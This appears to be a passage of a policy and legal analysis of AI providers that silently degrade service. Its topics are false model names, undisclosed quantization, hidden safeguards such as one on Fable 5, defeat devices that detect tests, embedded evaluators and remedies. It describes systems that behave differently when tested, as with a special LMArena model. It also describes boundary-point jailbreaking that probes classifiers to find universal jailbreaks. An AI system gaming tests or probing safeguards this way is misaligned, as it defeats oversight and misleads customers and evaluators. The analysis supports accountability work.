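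Fields that name the model prove little technically, but they can be useful in court. A reseller that labels another model's answers "gpt-5" makes a specific false statement with every reply, and the customer can keep a copy of each one. This helps customers more than a vague advertisement about quality would.

A large company can also negotiate its own terms. It could ask for a minimum numerical precision, notice before any change to the serving stack and the right to inspect logs. A subscriber who pays $20 a month has to accept the standard contract.

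### Four situations

The table applies these rules to four ways in which a provider could deliver less than a customer expects.

| Situation | Consumers | Business customers |
|---|---|---|
| A reseller gives a false model name | Clearly illegal in the US and the EU | Clearly a breach of contract |
| A host doesn't disclose quantization | Clear if it promised full precision, otherwise arguable | The same, but more depends on what is normal in the industry |
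| A provider quietly cuts reasoning effort when demand is high | A good claim in the EU, arguable in the US | Clear if the customer had chosen a level of effort, otherwise weak |
| A long system card discloses a limit, but the affected answers don't mention it | A good claim in the EU, arguable in the US | Arguable under US deception law, weak under most contracts |

A false model name is the easiest case because it is an express claim about what the customer is buying. Neither the FTC nor a business suing for breach of contract has to prove that the reseller intended to deceive, so a reseller can be liable even if its own supplier misled it. The FTC often treats small businesses as consumers, and EU rules on misleading advertising also protect business buyers.

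The customer's loss is also fairly easy to calculate. If a company paid $10,000 for answers from GPT-5, but the answers came from a model that would have cost $2,000 to use, it overpaid by $8,000. Recovering the money could be impossible, though, because most of the shadow APIs that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues studied were run by people with no verifiable identity.

Whether undisclosed quantization is deceptive depends on what the model's name implies. If a host advertises 16-bit weights and serves 8-bit ones, it makes a false claim. If it advertises only "Llama-3.1-70B", the case could be decided like that of the used cars or that of the Alaskan crafts. A customer could argue that anyone who pays the usual price for a named model expects the version its developer published. The host could reply that quantization is common and that customers have no fixed expectation. A customer survey might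 decide the question, but the FTC's lawyers had no such evidence in the Alaskan case.

"Full precision" doesn't mean the same thing for every model. OpenAI published most of the weights of gpt-oss-120b in a format of about 4 bits, so a host that serves the model in that format hasn't reduced its precision.

Whether a customer has a legal claim over reduced effort depends on whether they chose the effort level. When Microsoft's servers ignored the effort setting for gpt-oss-120b, customers who had selected high effort got medium. A business could call that a breach of contract even though it was an accident. But if the customer left the setting at its default and the contract allows the provider to adjust the service, the provider may not have broken any promise.

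In the EU, a consumer could argue that the weaker service fell below what Article 8 requires, or that the provider changed it without meeting the conditions in Article 19. The provider might answer that some variation at busy times is normal for such services, or that the change was minor. OpenAI's short, unannounced test with GPT-5.6 Sol would raise both arguments. In the US, the consumer would need to show that the advertising created an expectation of constant effort. That would be easier for a subscription sold as offering deeper reasoning than for a general chatbot.

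The hardest case is a limit like the original Fable 5 safeguard. The FTC considers the overall impression a company gives its customers, and it has often found fine print inadequate. In one case in the policy statement, it agreed that very few readers of a supermarket's advertisements would read the small print. But in another, it accepted fine print for "a qualification of only limited relevance". Anthropic could have argued that a limit affecting 0.03% of traffic fits that description.

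The answer may depend on which group of customers is considered. The organizations that would have encountered the safeguard were too few to be a significant minority of all customers, but they may have been a significant minority of companies that build AI models. Because these customers are experts, a court might expect them to read a system card, but even an expert who had read it would not have known which answers to distrust.

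A rival using Claude to build a competing model would have a weaker contract claim, because Anthropic's terms already forbade that use. A university researcher who studies how models learn might not be breaking the terms, and would have a better claim if the filter caught the work by mistake. The claim would be stronger still if the weakened answers contained deliberate errors, because a customer could reasonably take "limit effectiveness" to mean less helpful answers rather than wrong ones.

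## What new rules have been proposed, and would they work?

Whether a provider has broken existing law depends largely on what it told its customers. New rules could require providers to disclose more to customers, let outsiders check their service, or make honest service more profitable than cheating. Few proposals from 2026 deal directly with silent degradation. The most detailed is in *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), which examined how nine model developers and seven hosts disclose changes to their services.

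In the US Congress, the closest bill appears to be the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act. Representative Donald Beyer introduced it on March 26, 2026, and congress.wiki's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* lists no progress since then. The bill would give the FTC a year to write disclosure rules for large models. According to Alston Privacy, it would cover models that have more than 10 million monthly users or downloads, took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or pose significant risks to security, civil rights or public health. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) describes the bill as mainly about how companies train their models. The disclosures might therefore reveal little about a filter or router that a company adds afterwards.

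### Logging every change

Abraham and Bucknall propose three duties for providers that change a model after its release. The provider would have to evaluate the model again if the change shifts its abilities past a set threshold, significantly alters what it refuses or adds a dangerous ability. It would have to update the model's documentation if the model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts change too much. It would also have to log any change to the system prompt, a classifier, the router or the amount of computation per answer within a fixed period.

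The logging duty would have covered OpenAI's rerouting in ChatGPT and Codex, its brief cut in Sol's reasoning effort, and Anthropic's 100-word limit in Claude Code. It would have added little for Fable 5, because the hidden safeguard was there from launch and Anthropic had already described the rule. Users also can't tell from a log whether a rule affected a particular answer. Providers can't log faults they haven't noticed, though regular drift tests might have caught the 2025 routing error when it was at its worst, affecting 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

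Developers currently document new models better than changes to existing ones. Eight of the nine developers publish release notes, but only two flag changes that matter for safety. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. None of the nine let outsiders confirm that the model they were using was the one in the published safety tests. One person scored all the companies, and a co-author audited the evidence. Because the scores are based on public documents, they measure how much companies disclose, not how honest they are.

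Keeping a log would take providers little extra work, since they need records of their own changes anyway. Setting the thresholds is harder. Abraham and Bucknall offer theirs only as illustrations, and warn that a provider could keep its answers to the test prompts stable while its other answers change. Because providers would write their own logs, a regulator or auditor would have to check them against internal records.

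### Labels and receipts for each answer

On the day Fable 5 launched, Interconnects asked why Anthropic had no classifier to downgrade AI research requests openly, as it had for biology. Two days later, Anthropic adopted one. A legal duty of notice would require every provider to tell users when it deliberately sends a request to a weaker model or weakens its own answer. Under that duty, users would have learned of the switches in ChatGPT and Codex as they happened. The duty wouldn't reveal unintended faults, and a dishonest reseller would leave the notice off. It also wouldn't fit limits like those in Fable 5.2, which are in the weights and affect everyone.

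If a router chooses a model for every message, users would soon stop reading a notice that appeared on every reply. One solution is to require a notice only when a reply uses a weaker model or lower reasoning effort than the user selected, though the rule would have to define "weaker".

Some users would rather get no answer than a weaker one. For example, a researcher comparing models can leave a gap in the data, but an answer from the wrong model spoils the comparison. Anthropic already lets developers make this choice for their programs, and it could let people who use the app make it too.

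A signed receipt could give users more information by listing a hash of the weights, their precision, the version of the hidden instructions, the reasoning effort and any safeguard that altered the answer. Some hosts already publish some of this. Of the seven hosts in Abraham and Bucknall's sample, only Together AI stated the precision of the models it serves. Another host, Replicate, identifies each version of a model by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available.

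Replicate's hashes show only which version of a model the company claims to have run. Abraham and Bucknall believe the hashes let an evaluator verify that the model now being served is the one tested earlier, but customers still have to trust the host unless secure hardware or a cryptographic proof supports its claim. Even without that support, a receipt stating the model's precision would discourage undisclosed quantization, because a host that lied would be giving every customer written evidence against itself.

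Signing a receipt takes almost no computation. The bigger drawback is that if a receipt names a safeguard, attackers can read it too. A provider could avoid this by replacing that line with a hash, as it could with its hidden instructions, and later revealing the original only to an auditor or a court.

### Catching providers that cheat on tests

Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. The legal term for such a component is "defeat device", and *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes using it for AI too. Under Ferrara's definition, an AI system has a defeat device if something distinguishes tests from ordinary use, the system secretly behaves differently when it detects a test, and this improves the test result.

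Ferrara counts the special version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered on LMArena as a defeat device. A host that sent published test questions to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one would also be using a defeat device. The original Fable 5 safeguard probably wouldn't count, because it responded to a subject rather than a test and because Anthropic had declared the rule. A ban on defeat devices would help stop providers from cheating on audits, but it wouldn't cover most cases where they weaken a model on particular topics.

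Ferrara would borrow three measures from emissions law: mandatory comparisons between test conditions and real use, liability without proof of intent, and a right for third parties to bring cases. Outsiders were essential in the Volkswagen case, where researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road and found the discrepancy before the US regulator acted. Those researchers only needed cars to drive, whereas people who test AI services need accounts, which the provider can close.

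Six of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample have terms that prohibit benchmarking or could be read as prohibiting it. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under a clause against competing uses, and benchmarking was reportedly one of Anthropic's concerns. Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe harbor, a legal protection for people who test services in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a set period.

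Two of these conditions could weaken the protection. If testers had to notify the provider beforehand, the provider could recognize their accounts and give them better answers, so the notice should come afterwards. A ban on commercial aims could exclude companies such as Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, which do much of the public testing. Providers would worry about rivals posing as researchers, but a requirement to publish would make that less attractive. The safe harbor would help most with hosts and resellers, where tests on outputs already work fairly well, and would help little with a filter that affects 0.03% of traffic.

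### Evaluators inside the companies

An auditor with access to the provider's serving logs could easily find such a filter. An outsider who sent 10,000 ordinary requests would get only about three weakened answers, but the auditor could pick out the flagged requests directly. By checking a random sample of 400 flagged requests, the auditor could estimate what share were innocent to within about 5 percentage points. The auditor could then run the same requests with the safeguard off to see how much worse it had made the answers. The main drawback is the loss of privacy, because the auditor would read customers' conversations.

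In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They would check, among other things, "adherence to safety practices and commitments", according to a passage quoted in Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had begun to receive this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees have company equipment and workspace.

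OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 with four evaluators. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31. These promises are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Does this include what customers are served? |
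|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and, under Amodei's pledge, its safety commitments | Possibly, but its first two reports were about other matters |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control | No |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behavior | No |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and how well OpenAI monitors its models | No |
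| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | No |
| Auditors promised to the White House | Model safety | Not stated |

The scope of OpenAI's embedded evaluation program almost rules out checks on what customers receive. The company says the first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use", according to a statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. One of the pilot's four questions is whether models subvert control when OpenAI uses them internally, but none is about whether subscribers get the model they selected.

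Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will have six weeks of access from early December and will take no payment from OpenAI. They may request more access, which OpenAI can refuse, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can request redactions, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. An audit of the service customers get from AI providers could usefully copy the rule about publishing refusals, so that the public would at least know if a provider refused to show its serving logs.

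METR's access at Anthropic is broader. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto what METR publishes. Amodei's pledge could also cover Anthropic's statement, made when it released Fable 5.2, that it doesn't change certain research skills while the model is answering. METR could check this inside the company if it treated the statement as a safety commitment.

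METR's first two publications, both from November 5, covered a different subject. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers one section of a longer document. In the first, METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because the information "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic could give the same reason for redacting details of a safeguard against rival developers, so the public might learn that METR had checked such a safeguard without learning what the safeguard does.

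Critics doubt that these evaluators are independent or powerful enough. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers say OpenAI's program falls far short of the access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. These are serious weaknesses, but the evaluators' narrow scope matters more for silent degradation, because even a fully independent auditor won't find a hidden filter in a part of the service that it wasn't asked to examine.

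A safety auditor who measures only danger could also approve a filter that serves customers badly, such as one that stops 99% of dangerous requests but wrongly weakens the answers to 5,000 innocent ones. The auditor would also need to count the innocent requests affected and check whether those users received a notice. None of these arrangements covers small hosts or resellers, which outsiders can test more easily.

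### Contracts that make honesty pay

A business customer could agree on a test with its provider and demand a refund if the answers fail it. Return to the model that solves 80% of a set of mathematics problems and the substitute that solves 60%. Suppose each answer sells for 12 and costs the provider 10 with the real model or 2 with the substitute, so that cheating saves 8. If the provider refunds only wrong answers, cheating raises the chance of a refund by 20 percentage points. The refund must then be at least

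8 / (0.4 − 0.2) = 40

which is more than three times the price. An honest provider would also pay it on every fifth answer, for an average of 8 per answer, and would lose money unless it raised its price to at least 18.

Testing answers in batches works much better. If the provider owes a refund only when 72 or fewer of 100 answers are correct, an honest provider owes one about 3% of the time and one that always cheats owes one more than 99% of the time. Cheating on the whole batch saves 800, so a refund of about 830 is enough to deter it. The batch sells for 1,200, so an honest provider would lose only about 2% of its revenue to mistaken refunds. A provider that substitutes one answer in ten saves only 80, but the test rarely catches it, so deterring it takes a refund of roughly the whole bill.

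The customer would have to mix the test questions into its ordinary work so that the provider couldn't recognize them. This would be feasible for a large company but not for someone with a $20 subscription. The customer and provider would also need a way to settle disputes over marking, especially for tasks whose answers are less clear-cut than those in mathematics.

Economists have proposed similar ideas for the whole market. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes pay-for-preference, a scheme by Saig and colleagues that would base payment on judgments of the answers as well as their length. This would reduce the provider's incentive to cut quality in ways customers can't see.

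A gateway could also penalize hosts that customers complain about. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) studies a related problem in marketplaces where AI agents are the sellers and the platform sees only noisy, biased complaints. Suppose a host charges 12 per answer and saves 8 by cheating, and customers complain about 5% of honest answers and 8% of substituted ones. Because cheating raises the complaint rate by only 3 percentage points, deterring it takes a penalty of about 267 per complaint. An honest host would then pay over 13 per answer in penalties on average, more than it charges. Complaints are therefore better used to decide which hosts to test.

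Overbilling has a simpler remedy, which is to charge by the character instead of the token. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that charging by the token rewards a provider for reporting that it split words into more pieces than it did. Requiring the provider to reveal how it generated the text makes it hard for the provider to work out the most profitable way to cheat, but the paper includes a method that still overcharges users substantially without arousing suspicion. Charging by the character removes the incentive, because "unhelpful" has nine letters whether the software treats it as one token or two. This pricing wouldn't stop a provider from using a cheaper model, and customers couldn't count the characters in reasoning they can't see.

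### Does a visible safeguard have to block more?

Anthropic's main argument for hiding the Fable 5 safeguard was that people can probe a visible one, so it must cover more innocent requests. There is good evidence that people can probe visible safeguards. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* cites boundary-point jailbreaking, a UK AISI method that repeatedly adjusts a prompt according to whether a classifier flags it. The method found universal jailbreaks, which work for many different requests, against Anthropic's classifiers. A commenter on the essay wrote that the switch to a visible safeguard came with a much higher rate of false positives, which Anthropic hoped to reduce.

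A provider can make probing harder without hiding the safeguard. If one rewording in ten gets through, someone with 20 tries has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. If the provider suspends accounts after three flags, the chance falls to 27% per account, and an identity check makes new accounts harder to get. Suspensions would affect innocent people whose work is often flagged, as happened to some Codex users, so the provider would need to offer a quick appeal.

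It is also unclear how long secrecy protects a safeguard. Another commenter expected a well-funded state to study the answers for a few hours, learn to recognize the weakened ones and treat them as refusals. Someone replied by questioning whether an attacker who had never seen the model's full-strength answers could recognize weakened ones. This objection is persuasive while one model is far ahead of the rest, but less so once an attacker can compare that model's answers with an equally good competitor's.

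The choice isn't only between immediate notice and complete secrecy. In the table, each arrangement gives attackers and innocent users different information.

| Arrangement | What an attacker learns | What an affected innocent user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Notice on each answer | Whether this wording triggered the safeguard | That this answer is weaker |
| The category is public, but its boundary is secret | Which subject to be careful with | That answers on this subject may be weaker |
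| Notice after 30 days | The same as with immediate notice, but a month later | That an old answer was weaker |
| Notice only to verified users | Nothing, unless they have a verified account | That this answer is weaker, if they are verified |
| Full disclosure to an auditor only | Nothing | Nothing about this answer, but some assurance about the rule |

Anthropic more or less named the category in June, but this didn't satisfy the critics. According to the essay, its author's friends who worked on AI safety couldn't tell whether their research would trigger the safeguard and were very hesitant to use Fable. Naming a category publicly warns more people than the filter affects, and it doesn't help any of them tell whether the filter affected a particular answer.

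Delaying the notice works well against step-by-step searches. If an attacker needs 20 rounds of feedback, each building on the last, the search might take an afternoon with immediate notice and 20 months with a 30-day delay. But an attacker who sends 1,000 variations at once would get all the results after one month. A delayed notice could still reach researchers in time to correct their work before publishing it, but an engineer would already have paid for the failed training run.

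Another proposal is to give verified, legitimate users a way to learn which answers were affected. It appears in Claude Fable's replies in a conversation quoted in the essay, along with proposals for firm limits on scope and independent audits. A model's statements about its own treatment are weak evidence, and this model had searched the web for news about the policy, but the idea can be judged on its merits. Notifying verified users would help universities and established companies most. Students and hobbyists would find verification harder, and attackers could steal or buy a verified account.

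If a provider discloses a filter confidentially to an auditor, attackers learn nothing. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), a legal study, calls disclosure to the public the gold standard when a system acts on the public's behalf, but accepts other audiences as alternatives or complements. An auditor could confirm that a filter covers only what the provider says it does, and notice if it expanded. But a user who had received a bad answer would still not know to discard it, so an audit works better with delayed notice than alone. Sealed receipts would let the auditor check that the provider hadn't altered its records.

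The case for limited secrecy is strongest when a single successful attack could be catastrophic. Suppose a hidden biology filter makes 5,000 innocent users lose a working day each per year, or about 20 years of work in total. If hiding the filter lowered the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people by one in 10,000, it would save ten lives a year on average. Most people would accept that exchange if the weakened answers only left information out and an auditor confirmed that the filter stayed narrow. But nobody outside the company can check the one-in-10,000 estimate, and a provider could use a similar estimate to justify almost any hidden rule.

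Supporters of a flat ban can argue that secrecy affects many more people than the safeguard itself does. Suppose a safeguard weakens 300 of a million answers, but 50,000 answers go to people who work close enough to the subject to worry that theirs were weakened. If each of them spends five extra minutes checking, they lose about 4,200 hours in total, or 14 hours for every weakened answer. Trust is also slow to return. Interconnects praised Anthropic's quick reversal but said it didn't fully repair the broken trust.

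A ban would also be easier to enforce than a rule with exceptions. An auditor would only have to look for altered answers that carried no notice, without judging whether the secrecy was justified. Providers could still refuse dangerous requests or openly hand them to a weaker model. But some might respond by building more limits into the model's weights, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.2. Everyone would then lose the restricted abilities, including people whose requests a filter would not have affected.

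These arguments support notice as the general rule, with at most a narrow exception, approved by an outside auditor, for catastrophic misuse. A safeguard against rival developers doesn't fit that exception well. If the safeguard misses a request, a competitor gets some help that it may be able to buy elsewhere, and if the safeguard flags too many, the provider may benefit from the mistakes. The case for secrecy is much stronger for biological weapons, yet according to the essay, Anthropic chose to hide only the AI safeguard.
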